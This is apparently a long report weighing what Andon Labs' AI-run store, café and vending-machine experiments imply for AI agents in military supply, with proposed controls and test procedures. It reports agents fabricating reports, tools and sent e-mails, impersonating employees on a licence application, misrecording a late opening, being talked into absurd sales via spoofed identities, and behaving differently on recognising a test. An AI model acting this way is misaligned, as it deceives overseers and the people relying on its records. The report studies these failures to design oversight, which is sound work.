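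Suppose a unit's agent messages a garage near the base and agrees to pay $1,800 for a truck repair. The garage does the work and sends a bill, but it has no binding contract. It has to wait while the contracting office decides whether to ratify the deal, and it might never get paid. Ratification also shouldn't become routine. The older version of the regulation, FAR's *Ratification of unauthorized commitments*, warned agencies not to use it in a way that encouraged more such commitments, and an agent could make dozens in a morning. The unit can prevent most of this by letting the agent ask for quotes but not accept them, and by telling suppliers to start work only with an order signed by a contracting officer.

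A separate law covers spending. According to GAO's *Antideficiency Act*, federal employees may not commit the government to spending more than Congress has provided, or to spending money before Congress has provided it. They also may not hire people without legal authority, except in emergencies that threaten human life or property, and a few missing drinks would be unlikely to meet that standard. Employees who break the law risk suspension, dismissal, fines or prison, and the agency head must report the violation to the President and Congress. These penalties would not deter an AI agent, so the limits have to be built into the software it uses.

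### Ordinary controls for an agent

Most of what Anthropic tried already has an equivalent in military supply.

| Safeguard in the shop | Equivalent in a supply unit | What it does not catch |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost on display | Catalogue price and last price paid, shown on the order | An unnecessary order at a fair price |
| Customer and order database | A shared record of requests and goods due in | Entries that were false from the start |
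| Payment before ordering | Confirmation that funds are available | A purchase that the unit can afford but doesn't need |
| Price and delivery check | A supplier's reply before the unit promises a date | A supplier that is wrong or dishonest |
| Human approval of purchases | An authorised person's approval | Promises that involve no payment yet |
| Separate merchandise agent | Separate agents for, say, food and vehicle parts | Mistakes that both agents make |
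| Supervising agent | Review by a supervisor | Anything that both find convincing |

The shop lacked separation of duties, a control that supply organisations rely on heavily. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards* (the Green Book) tells federal agencies to consider dividing authority, custody and accounting among different people. The person who requests a part, for example, should not also approve the order and sign for the delivery. If one agent does all three jobs, it can order 40 filters by mistake, approve its own order and record a delivery that never came, and the documents will all match.

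Splitting the work among three copies of the same agent does not really fix this. GAO warns that separation fails when employees collude. Agents can produce the same result without any dishonest intent, as Claudius and Seymour did when they talked each other into accepting the board papers. It is safer for a mechanic to request the part, the agent to prepare the order, an authorised person to approve it and someone at the dock to record what arrives. If the unit has too few people for that, the Green Book allows other controls. For example, a neighbouring unit could make surprise stock counts.

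The Green Book also advises managers to consider controls that prevent mistakes before controls that detect them, and notes that automated controls tend to be more reliable than manual ones. A spending limit can prevent mistakes and be automated, but a simple limit is easy to get around. If the limit is $500 per order, an agent buying $1,800 worth of tyres can place four orders of $450. The agent might not intend to evade the limit, and might just be looking for another way to get the tyres after the software rejects the full order. The software should therefore add up all orders for the same item or supplier over a week and block the agent from changing the limit.

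### What approval costs

Human approval takes time, and an agent can produce orders faster than anyone can read them. If an agent proposed 200 orders a day and each careful review took three minutes, reviewing them all would take ten hours. A supply sergeant with one hour to spare would have 18 seconds per order, enough time to approve it but not to check whether the unit already has the part.

If the software can approve the 180 routine orders that are within the limits, the sergeant can review the other 20 properly in that hour. Another half hour would cover ten of the routine orders, picked at random. If one of the 180 is bad each day, this sample will catch one every 18 working days on average. That is too slow to stop any particular mistake, but it would eventually reveal a recurring one.

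Delay can also cost more than the mistake a review would prevent. If a truck needs a $40 relay and the commander values each day of its use at $300, a one-day wait for approval loses $300 of use to avoid wasting $40. Orders for cheap, common parts should therefore be approved automatically. For expensive parts needed urgently, the unit needs somebody who can approve an order at night.

Approval becomes routine. Someone who has approved 500 correct orders in a row will probably look less closely at the next one, and refusing an order takes more effort than accepting it because the reviewer has to give a reason. The approval screen can help by showing the stock on hand, the last price paid and the original request instead of the agent's argument for buying. A commander can also measure how often reviewers miss bad orders by adding a few deliberately faulty ones to the queue, with a software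 block to keep them from reaching a supplier.

Suppose an agent misses 10% of these faulty orders and its reviewer misses 60%. Even if their errors are independent, 6% of the faulty orders will get through, about as many as two capable models would both miss if their errors were as closely correlated as those Hossain and colleagues measured. In that case, the commander would do better to shorten the reviewer's queue than to add a second signature.

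## How far the shop results carry over to military logistics today

How many of these safeguards an army needs depends on what it lets its agents do. At the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which manages the US armed forces' global supply chain, the clearest example so far of agents' work is answering questions. GovCIO Media's *AI's Impact on Warfighting Starts With Logistics* reports that DLA already uses agents in customer service and in its IT infrastructure. Adarryl Roberts, the agency's chief information officer, compared DLA to Amazon because customers keep calling to ask where their package is. Help-desk staff have to check 24 or 25 systems to find out, while a virtual agent lets customers look for the answer without talking to anyone.

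DLA has been more cautious about its main job. It looked at tools such as ChatGPT and decided that logistics operations needed more accurate and deterministic AI. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, but language models usually don't. The erratic orders of the beer-game agents show why planners have reason to want that consistency.

The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) opened a centre in July 2026 to spread AI through its work over 18 months (Goulait, 2026, *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations*). Its director, Major General Stephanie Howard, wants staff to see the stock in every warehouse, down to the bin, on one screen. She said the next step beyond that would be agents that run in the background and flag problems. The Department of Defense reports that DLA also has a new data tool for military clothing, meant to improve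 forecasts and spot shortages early. That tool may not use a language model.

| Use at DLA | Status | What the software does | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' queries | In use | Advises | The customer |
| IT infrastructure | In use | Not specified | Not specified |
| Forecasting clothing needs | In use | Advises | Supply staff |
| Flagging problems in the background | Planned | Advises | Supply staff |
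| Mapping warehouses and suppliers at risk, for example from a wildfire | Planned | Advises | Supply staff |

Neither GovCIO Media nor Goulait names the models or describes an agent that places orders, releases stock or signs for property by itself. Both rely on officials who are promoting the technology, and neither gives an error rate. DLA is only one organisation, and the Army, the other services and foreign forces may give their agents more or less authority.

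DLA's limits may not last either. Roberts argued in Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency's end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025) that the Pentagon had to adopt AI quickly to keep up with China and Russia. Andon Labs' real businesses provide the best evidence of what happens when an agent can spend money and direct staff.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month, gave Luna a $100,000 budget and told it to open a store and make a profit. Fortune reports that a lead agent runs the firm's real businesses, with sub-agents for purchasing, customer communication and logistics.

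The store opened in April 2026 with a strange selection of goods. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a *New York Times* report, describes two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms, and candles in every shape, size and smell. *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), from the Polish site Spider's Web, reports that Luna also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff and then put them on sale, and that scheduling errors closed the store for several days. Luna at first scheduled too few people on busy weekends, and changed the rota after a discussion with the team.

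The same staffing mistake could happen at a military warehouse. If nobody is at the issue counter, a unit can't collect its alternators, even if the stock figures are accurate.

The dismissal that Andon Labs disclosed in August shows a different weakness. Luna had spent months issuing warnings and arranging extra training over the employee's lateness, Stan reports, but it had lost track of the policy on when to do more. Meanwhile, the store sometimes stayed closed for hours, according to *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026). After being reminded of the policy, Luna moved quickly and recommended a replacement who may have been underqualified and had missed the first interview.

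Stan names the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the store opened with. But NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* quotes a post in which Andon Labs said that Luna was using Opus 4.8 by the time of the dismissal, and that most models would also have dismissed the employee. The firm had replayed the dismissal with seven models. A replay can test whether a model would dismiss the employee, but it can hardly test whether the model would have remembered the policy for months.

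Luna was no stricter when it ran on a still newer model, Claude Fable 5. In July, an employee announced a half-hour delay but opened the store 91 minutes late. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna logged this as "no issue". The leniency is harmless, but the log entry would mislead anyone trying to find out why sales were low that morning. A supply agent that recorded a late convoy this way would hide the delay from headquarters.

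The store has lost money throughout. By late April it was down about $13,000, according to the Ukrainian site bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which cites Bloomberg. Observer reports Luna's own estimate of about $14,300 in monthly costs against $6,000 to $8,000 in revenue, which implies a monthly loss of $6,300 to $8,300. NDTV reports that the bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, an average of about $7,800 a month, which is within that range.

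These losses are weak evidence of how well AI agents would do supply work. More than half of the costs are rent, which Andon Labs agreed to, and an employee told Axios that the staff were not pushing sales. Axel Backlund told Observer that Luna had done well at setting prices and handling logistics. He has an interest in saying so, but the surplus candles don't disprove his claim, because choosing goods and getting them delivered on time are separate skills.

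### The café in Stockholm

At Andon Café, which opened in mid-April, an agent called Mona gives orders to human baristas. Mona runs on Google's Gemini, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), so its mistakes help show which problems are not limited to Claude.

Mona began well. It read the lease, made a prioritized task list, and hired two baristas. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that the café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,659) in its first two weeks. Mona also sold a customer 300 coffees in advance for $952, and charged a startup $317 to name a pastry after it for three months. But Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that when sales had passed $5,700, less than $5,000 of the original budget remained.

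Mona's purchasing errors are closer to military supply problems than anything that happened at the San Francisco store. Mona missed its main wholesaler's ordering deadlines five times and had to buy replacements through an expensive grocery delivery service. One emergency order arrived at five in the morning, and a barista came in on his day off to receive it. Mona also placed ten separate orders with one supplier of disposables within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees.

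Mona also placed orders that made no sense for the café's kitchen. It bought 120 eggs although the café has no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account that when fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

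In the most serious incident, which involved no goods, Mona posed as an Andon Labs employee when applying for an alcohol licence. Observer reports that it did so because it expected officials to give a human priority. PYMNTS reports that it impersonated two employees. Agents in Vending-Bench 2 could treat lying as part of a game, but Mona was dealing with real officials. A logistics agent that expects a depot to respond faster to a captain than to a computer would have the same reason to sign with a captain's name.

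### Inventions at the office machines

Andon Labs' August 2025 safety report describes agents that made up information when pressed for an answer. Lukas Petersson asked one, running on OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b model, for the latest monthly safety inspection report on its vending machine, which did not exist. In its written reasoning, the agent noted that it had no file and could not send e-mail. It then produced a false link and a summary with an inspection date, a finding of no fire hazards and a repair to the cabinet hinges, and claimed to have e-mailed the report.

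Another agent, running on GPT-5, claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart and stopped before payment. When Backlund questioned this, it made up a name, inputs and outputs for the tool, which did not exist. Andon Labs found that in nearly all the deception it saw, an agent made something up to please the person asking.

The same eagerness cost money. A Claude Sonnet 4 agent devised a "happy hour" during which it offered $50 in store credit for $1. When one customer asked for a thousand of these, the agent agreed to give $50,000 in credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. It also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. After someone asked whether the offer was affordable, the agent sought advice from Andon Labs and cancelled the orders.

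Another trick worked because Andon Labs had connected the agents to Slack in a way that showed them only users' names. People copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No one received a laptop, because a human still had to make the final purchase. Human review also stopped an e-mail in which an agent tried to license algorithms from MIT for a customer with an imaginary budget of $1 million.

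These incidents come from seven machines with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. Andon Labs concluded that its agents were not ready to manage businesses alone, and none had made a meaningful profit even with regular help. The models are now old, but agents still invent details. Luna told NBC in a 2026 telephone interview why it had chosen a particular tea for the store. Minutes later, according to Moneywise, Luna sent an e-mail admitting that the store sold no tea and that it tended to fabricate plausible details under pressure.

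### Why the shops may predict trouble in supply units

No shop experiment has measured how an agent performs in a military supply unit, so applying the shop results to military logistics is an inference. It is only as strong as the reasons for thinking that the causes of failure are the same in both settings. Andon Labs' safety report is about running businesses, and Roberts's remark about Amazon was about customers looking for their packages, not experiments with agents.

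The shop results may carry over partly because armies will probably buy similar models. DLA's choice of models is not public, and a military version could have extra training. But Claude, GPT and Gemini models have all made false records or claims, or ordered things that nobody could use, so an army could not avoid these problems just by picking another developer. It would have to show that its own version behaves differently.

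Duration is a stronger reason to expect the shop results to carry over. Just as Luna lost its attendance policy, a supply agent might lose an instruction from January to inspect every shipment from a certain contractor. This kind of error can't appear in a test that lasts an afternoon. Military supply runs for longer than any of the shops have, with more rules and frequent changes of staff, so an agent has more chances to forget an instruction and fewer people will remember it.

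Both settings also have unreliable partners, though the café shows that the agent may be the unreliable one. Suppose a depot's truck leaves every Tuesday and takes only the orders that arrive by noon on Monday. If an agent sends its order at two o'clock that Monday, it delays every repair that depends on the order by a week. A café can sometimes make up for a missed order by using a grocery service, but a military unit can't get a fuel pump that way.

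An agent's mistakes may do more harm in military logistics than in the shops because people may take longer to notice them. The baristas told Mona about the eggs within the first week, because they worked in the kitchen and could see that it had no stove. Unsold candles become noticeable after a month or two. A spare part ordered for the wrong version of a truck can sit in its box for a year until someone needs it, and by then the agent may have ordered the same part for other units.

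### Why they may not

Customers at the office machines often tried to cause trouble. Andon Labs reports that people at every site usually tried to trick the agents several times a day, and concedes that this makes the tests less realistic. These attempts weaken the evidence about persuasion, but they barely affect the evidence about forgetting and ordering, because pranksters did not cause Mona's missed deadline, her egg purchase or Luna's empty rota.

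Better scaffolding would prevent many of these failures. A calendar could alert Mona an hour before the wholesaler's deadline, and a time clock could apply the attendance policy without relying on memory. Showing the agents a unique number for each user would remove the flaw behind the MacBook sale. This is a good reason to expect a well-built military system to do better than a shop, but a weaker reason to trust any particular system, because Luna failed despite having a memory, security cameras and a program that compared its behaviour with its instructions. The attendance policy was Luna's own, so it may not have been among the instructions that the program checked. Andon Labs admits that it is difficult to find all such gaps before an agent starts work.

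Military units also don't aim for profit. That removes the reason to bluff about a soda price, although a target for fill rates can create another reason to lie. But some of the worst failures went against the profit goal. The agent sold $50,000 in credit for $1,000 because a customer wanted it and praised the idea. Changing the goal would not prevent this kind of failure, because soldiers will want things from a supply agent too.

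The small number of cases is a more serious limitation. Andon Labs itself calls the dismissal "a single event", as quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). There is one store, one café and a handful of vending machines, and the incidents that reach the public are the ones that are entertaining to read about. People know about Mona's ten orders in 48 hours because they were absurd. Without a count of the orders Mona placed correctly, nobody can calculate an error rate or compare it with a human supply clerk's. The cases can show that a type of failure happens in real businesses, but not how often it would happen in a warehouse.

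Models are improving quickly too, and the agents that now top Vending-Bench 2 rarely fall into the long spirals seen in 2025. But simulation scores may rise while weaknesses that matter in a real workplace remain. Luna's store went through at least three successively newer models between April and July, and the newest still logged a 91-minute delay as no issue. One log entry doesn't prove that nothing improved, but it suggests that an army should not treat a higher score as evidence that a specific weakness is gone.

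Finally, logistics software rejects entries that a shop's chat channel would accept, just as AutoVend's simulation rejected impossible transfers. It could also block a sale at a fraction of the catalogue price. But these checks would have caught few of the mistakes at the café.

| Mona's mistake | Would a check for invalid entries stop it? |
|---|---|
| Eggs for a kitchen with no stove | No, the order is valid |
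| Canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches | No, the order is valid |
| Ten orders within 48 hours | No, unless the software also limits repeat orders |
| Five missed deadlines | No, there is no entry to reject |
| Posing as an employee | Yes, if every message carries a verified identity |

The software would need a record of the kitchen's equipment to catch the mistake with the eggs. Military supply has an advantage because a unit's property records list its vehicles, so a program could flag a request for an alternator that fits none of them, provided the records are correct.

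### Conditions that no shop has faced

In a war, an enemy would have reasons to deceive a supply agent and the resources to do it well. The people who copied a Slack profile wanted cheap laptops, or just wanted to see whether the trick would work, and their request was strange enough for a reviewer to notice. An enemy who stole a real account might ask for something ordinary, such as sending 40 fuel filters to the wrong base. Andon Labs' monitoring would probably miss this request. Its oversight agents read short stretches of conversation and look for obvious misbehaviour, and the firm says they often can't tell whether a statement is true.

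Broken communications are another danger, as a minor incident with the office machines suggests. Customers were asking for refunds that only Andon Labs staff could pay, and for a time the staff were slow to respond. The chief executive agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, began to describe the delay as a nuclear payment apocalypse. It complained in one message of 30 minutes without a response and wrote many useless notes and tasks in the same style. In extreme cases, according to the safety report, agents that talk themselves into such urgency stop using their tools efficiently.

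A forward unit may lose contact for two days. If a program woke a waiting agent every ten minutes during that time, the agent could write up to 288 alarmed messages, reading the earlier ones before writing each new one. Newer models may well be less prone to this, but a simple rule is safer. The program should leave the agent idle until a reply arrives or a set time passes. If no reply arrives in that time, the program should have the agent hand the problem to a person on the spot.

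An outage could also cut the unit off from the agent itself. DLA is moving its data into a single cloud environment, which helps staff while the network is working. If the unit loses its connection to both the agent and its records, the storeroom needs a recent local copy of its stock list and soldiers who still know how to use it to issue parts.

DLA's leaders hope that AI will help with a third problem, sudden surges in demand. At a conference in February 2026, they said AI was one of the tools that could help sustain a long war against a major power by improving prediction. They added that this would work only with strong supply chains and a strong industrial base, the Department of Defense reports.

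The shop experiments barely tested how agents handle surges in demand. Luna's weekend rush was small and came every week, but Luna still had too few people on duty at first. Vendo's conference orders were closer to a surge, and Vendo lost track of several of them. The start of a war would bring far more requests, and more of them would be unusual, because units would be using equipment in ways their records don't cover.

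Suppose a warehouse normally gets 100 requests a day and the agent passes the unusual ones, 5% of the total, to a supervisor who spends three minutes on each. That takes 15 minutes. If requests rise to 600 a day and 30% are unusual, the supervisor has 180 to review, which takes nine hours. The supervisor's work has grown 36-fold after only a sixfold rise in requests. The agent would still help by handling the other 420 at any hour, provided that commanders have decided beforehand who will help the supervisor with the reviews.

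### Which failures are likely to transfer

The ratings below are judgements, because nobody has measured any of these failures in a supply unit. They depend on whether a failure needs something only a shop has, such as prices to haggle over, and whether it happened without pranksters and with recent models.

| Failure | Main evidence | Likely transfer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting things that don't exist or haven't happened | Luna's tea; Vendo's purchases; the invented inspection report | High | Seen in several models, often without any trick |
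| Forgetting a rule or deadline | Luna's attendance policy; Mona's wholesaler | High without software reminders | More rules and longer service than in a shop |
| Valid orders that make no sense | Candles, eggs, ten orders in 48 hours | Medium | Limits catch repeated orders better than unsuitable ones |
| Giving way to persuasion | Store credits; $5 laptops; forged board papers | Medium | Entitlement rules leave less to the agent, but an enemy would try harder |
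| Spiralling when nobody answers | The early Vending-Bench runs; the refund crisis | Medium | Rarer in newer models, but outages are more common in war |
| Lying to get a better result | Unpaid refunds; Mona's licence application | Uncertain | Depends on the model and on what the unit rewards |
| Losing money on sales | Cheap tungsten cubes; Andon Market's losses | Low | Supply units don't live on profit |

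The failure at the top of the table could affect the virtual agent that DLA already uses to tell customers where their packages are. That agent has no authority to order or issue anything, but it could still give customers false information, as Andon Labs' agents did about the status of special orders. DLA's agent has 24 or 25 systems to search, so it has many chances to miss the relevant one. If it tells a unit that its fuel pump is two days away when the order has failed, the unit will wait instead of ordering again. DLA can reduce this risk by having the agent show the shipping record and its date next to the answer and, when it finds no record, say that it doesn't know.

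## Testing an agent before giving it authority

An officer who wants an agent to do more than answer questions about packages has little official guidance on how to test one. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has detailed rules for testing AI systems under realistic conditions but excludes generative AI, including language models, until test procedures for it mature. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development.

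Congress has ordered the Department to write a common framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, an unofficial source, gives June 2027 as the deadline. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's AI office, says it is also writing a playbook for developing and deploying agents. It already offers a set of assessments for generative AI projects, announced in its *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024).

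Staff are already building agents. CDAO (2026) reported that the Department's GenAI.mil platform had more than 1.6 million users by June 2026, and that those users deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in its first six months. That count doesn't separate agents that summarise documents from agents that can change a stock record. But with so many in use, one could easily be working in a supply account before anyone has tested it there.

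The procedure below is a proposal for officers who have to decide before the official framework arrives. Some of its rules come from the manual, and the rest are based on how the shop agents failed.

### What the agent may do, and what counts as failure

Suppose an officer wants an agent to keep a warehouse stocked with common truck parts. The officer first lists every action the software makes possible and decides which ones the agent may take. It may read stock records and unfilled requests, and it may draft orders for filters, belts and relays. It may not cancel a unit's request, change a stock count or sign for anything. The developers then leave out the tools for the forbidden actions, so nobody has to rely on the agent to follow the list.

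The officer also needs a written ruling on whose authority the agent's requisitions would carry, because only authorised people may make them. If the lawyers decide that a person must submit each requisition, the trial should go no further than having the agent draft them.

Next, the officer writes down what counts as failure, since almost any single mistake looks excusable afterwards. A run could fail if the agent issues a part to someone not entitled to it, reports something that contradicts records it could see, or leaves more than 2% of the records wrong. It could also fail if a part that a vehicle can't run without is out of stock for longer than it would have been under a conventional inventory program.

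| Measure | On a copy of the records | While the agent drafts | While it acts within a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong records | Entries that differ from the test program's true figures | Draft entries that differ from a shelf count | Posted entries that differ from a shelf count |
| Stockouts on critical items | Days without stock in the replay | Shortages that the clerk's order prevented and the draft would not have | Days without stock in the warehouse |
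| Unauthorised issues | Attempts, including those the software blocked | Drafts for people with no right to the part | Parts issued, and attempts blocked |
| False reports | Statements that contradict records the agent could see | The same | The same, plus complaints from units |
| Time to detect an error | From a planted error to the first alarm | From a faulty draft to the clerk's correction | From a wrong entry to its discovery |

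Testers should count blocked attempts too, because the block may fail one day. Staff will miss some planted errors. If testers plant 20 errors and staff find 18 of them within two days, the average detection time for those 18 would leave out the two that matter most. The report should list those two as undetected for the whole run.

### Replaying past months

The first test uses a copy of the warehouse's records on a computer that cannot send real orders. The agent gets a past month's requests, e-mails and receipts in the order they arrived, and acts on the copy. For the systems it covers, the manual requires test data that developers never see and that has no overlap with the training data. The officer can follow the same rule by giving the developers six months of past data for adjusting their prompts and keeping another six months for testing.

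The old records may be wrong, so the best months to replay are those that began and ended with a full count. The records also can't show everything that would have happened if the agent had been placing the orders. If it orders 60 filters where the clerk ordered 40, the test program has to make up a delivery date. To check the program, testers can feed it the clerk's actual orders and see whether it reproduces that month's shortages. Shi and colleagues ran a similar check for AutoVend by filling simulated machines with the stock that real ones had held and comparing the sales.

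Most test runs can last a month, but a few should last a year because some failures take months to appear, as when Luna lost track of its store's attendance policy.

### Late trucks and false captains

The testers then make deliveries less reliable. AutoVend's instructions warned agents that goods might arrive early or late, and a daily report listed delayed orders. A supply clerk often has to discover delays without such a list, so some test runs should leave it out.

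| What happens | Correct record | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing arrives | 0 on hand, 40 on order | Wait until a set deadline, then have someone check the shelf |
| 25 arrive | 25 on hand, 15 on order | Ask when the other 15 will come |
| The order arrives twice | 80 on hand, 0 on order | Report the 40 extra filters to the depot |
| 40 arrive, but nobody records them | 0 on hand, 40 on order until someone checks | Have someone check the shelf before reordering |

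The testers also pose as requesters who claim a rank they don't hold, forge a commander's approval or falsely say that the ordering system is down. The manual already requires attempts to deceive the AI in the systems it covers. The testers should be people who did not build the agent, and they should continue for weeks, because the newspaper's shop agent resisted a few colleagues before it gave in to a larger group.

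The same test should include honest requesters with real emergencies, whose messages look much like the false ones. Otherwise an agent could pass by refusing everybody. An agent that turns away all 20 liars but delays 15 of 20 real emergencies until morning isn't fit for a warehouse that supports convoys.

### Clerks and a conventional program

Several clerks and a conventional inventory program should work through the same months with the same disturbances, so that none gets an easier test. The program needs fewer runs than the agent because its results vary less. In AutoVend, the standard deviation of the rule-based baseline's results was only 1.1% of the average across three random seeds. It was about 11% for three of the agents and 45.6% for Kimi K3, even though every agent run used the same seed.

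The fairest test compares a clerk using the program with a clerk using both the program and the agent, because a warehouse is unlikely to go without a clerk or the program. Testers should count the hours each clerk spends, including time spent checking the agent's drafts. The manual also calls for testing whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. Testers can plant mistakes in the drafts and time how long the clerk takes to respond. If the agent does no better than the program alone, the warehouse should use the program, which is cheaper and easier to predict.

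Averages can mislead the officer. Suppose trucks wait two days for parts in each of 20 simulated months under one agent. Under a second agent, they wait one day in 19 of the months and 20 days in the other. The second agent has the better average, 1.95 days against 2, but it left trucks idle for most of one month. If that month came during a deployment, saving a day in each of the other months would not make up for it.

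The officer should therefore see each operator's average result and its worst run, and should read the whole log of the worst run. All operators have to be given the same number of runs, because the worst of many runs tends to be worse than the worst of a few.

### How many clean runs are enough

If an agent fails in a share p of its runs, the chance that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)^n. Testers can't observe p, but they can ask how high it could be before n clean runs in a row became very unlikely. Setting that chance at 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

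upper bound on failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Vending-Bench usually tests an agent in five runs, but even five successful runs can't rule out that the agent fails almost half the time. An agent that fails in one run out of ten has a 59% chance of completing five runs without failing. In Backlund and Petersson's original experiment, o3-mini increased its net worth in four of five runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three. A difference of one run is almost no evidence of which was more reliable.

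GPT-6.1 Sol beat AutoVend's baseline in all three of its runs. That count alone is compatible with losing to the baseline 63% of the time. The true loss rate is probably much lower, because the model's average was almost three standard deviations above the baseline. But even with that margin, three ordinary runs don't rule out a rare disaster.

The formula holds only if the runs are independent, so testers need to vary the months, the delays and the parties who lie to the agent. A run with 3,000 transactions still counts as one run, because a single false belief early on can cause errors in all the transactions that follow.

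Larger tests are affordable. AutoVend's figures imply that one 180-day run cost roughly $240 in model fees for GPT-6.1 Sol and $3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. At those prices, 299 runs would cost about $72,000 with Sol and $900 with Flash. Most Vending-Bench runs took five to ten hours, but many can run at once. The clerks would cost more than the models, but they don't need 299 runs each.

An upper bound of 1% on an agent's monthly failure rate may still be too high. If 50 warehouses each used an agent that failed in 1% of months, the army could expect about six failures a year.

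### When the agent recognises the test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would at work, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. The shop simulations gave their agents many clues that the shops weren't real. AutoVend's instructions said that each day was one turn and that the agent had to end it with a tool named "end_day". In the first Vending-Bench, o3-mini wrote that it would "advance the simulation to the next day".

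Andon Labs has since seen a model's suspicion that it was in a simulation influence its decision. Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to simulated customers, and recognising the simulation seems to have made it behave worse. Opus 4.8 mostly cited possible punishment when it refused dishonest plans, so a model like it might behave best when it thinks it is being graded. This evidence is too limited to show how often either effect occurs.

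An agent's awareness that it is being tested matters most for tests of conduct, because an agent that doesn't lie during a month-long test might still lie in other conditions. It matters less for tests of ability, since an agent that correctly records 25 filters out of 40 has shown that it can, whether or not it believed the warehouse was real.

Suppose an agent completes 299 runs without a false report, but in 240 of them its written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. Those 240 runs may be weak evidence of how it would behave in real work. Counting only the other 59 raises the upper bound on its false-report rate from 1% to 5% (at 95% confidence), and even 5% may be too low, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

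Testers can partly measure how an agent's behavior changes when it believes it is being tested. They can run two sets of the same simulated months, telling the agent in one set that it is in a test and in the other that the warehouse is real. If it lies more often in one set, its conduct depends on what it believes, and the officer shouldn't rely on the results from the set with fewer lies. Matching results are mildly reassuring, but the agent may not have believed what it was told.

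Removing clues that the agent is being tested also helps. The clock should advance on its own, and messages should contain the warehouse's usual spelling mistakes and missing details. Impostors should be rare, because 20 in one afternoon would make even a human clerk suspicious.

### From drafting to acting within a limit

After the replays, the agent drafts orders and entries for real requests, while a clerk still makes the decisions. For a random sample of requests, the clerk should decide before seeing the draft, because people tend to accept a plausible answer that is already on the screen. When the clerk's decision differs from the draft, someone has to find out which was right, since the clerk may have missed a delivery.

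This stage is more realistic than a replay, but it produces evidence slowly. Three months of drafting in one warehouse gives three monthly runs, and 59 runs would take almost five years. Replays therefore have to supply most of the runs, while drafting shows whether the agent behaves similarly with real requests.

Evidence from individual entries accumulates faster. If a warehouse makes 300 entries a month, an agent would need to draft about 600 in a row correctly, or two months' worth, to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.5%. That calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they won't be if the agent misunderstands one supplier's delivery notes.

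If the drafts are good enough, the agent can start placing orders for a few cheap parts. The earlier measurements of how long errors go unnoticed can help set the spending limit:

daily limit = largest acceptable loss ÷ longest time to detect an error

If the warehouse can accept a loss of $2,000 and the slowest planted error took eight days to find, the agent may spend $250 a day. If one error stayed hidden for 30 days, until the monthly count, the limit falls to about $67 a day. The warehouse can raise the limit by counting stock more often. Some harm can't be measured in money, so the software should also stop the agent from issuing the last few units of any critical part.

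The officer should extend one permission at a time, for example by adding tyres or raising the limit but not both. If something then goes wrong, the cause is easier to find.

### When to stop, and when to test again

Some events should end the trial the same day, however well the agent has performed. They include issuing a part to someone not authorized to receive it, reporting a figure that the agent's own records contradict, using another person's login, and trying to change a count, a log or its own spending limit. Smaller problems should only pause the trial, such as record accuracy below 98% or a review queue that the clerks can't keep up with.

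To stop the agent, staff take away its power to change anything but keep its logs. They then count every item it handled and check its open orders with the suppliers. According to the manual, testers should support automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. In a warehouse, the safer mode is a clerk using the conventional program, so the clerks need to stay in practice.

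The officer also has to decide in advance how many runs the trial will have. An agent that fails in 5% of its runs has about a 5% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. If the developers may attempt the whole trial ten times without fixing anything, the chance that the agent passes at least once rises to 39%. After a failure, they should find the cause, fix it and restart the trial with months the agent hasn't seen.

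A new model needs to go through the whole test again, because newer versions have not reliably behaved as well as older ones. The manual requires testers to evaluate the effects of model updates even after a system is in service. This testing could conflict with the Department's January 2026 strategy, which calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

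The replays could fit into 30 days, since the software already exists and many can run at once, but the two months of drafting could not. The new model could start drafting within the 30 days while the old one keeps its limited authority, which would satisfy the strategy if drafting counts as use. For this to work, the contract must require the supplier to announce updates and keep the old version available.

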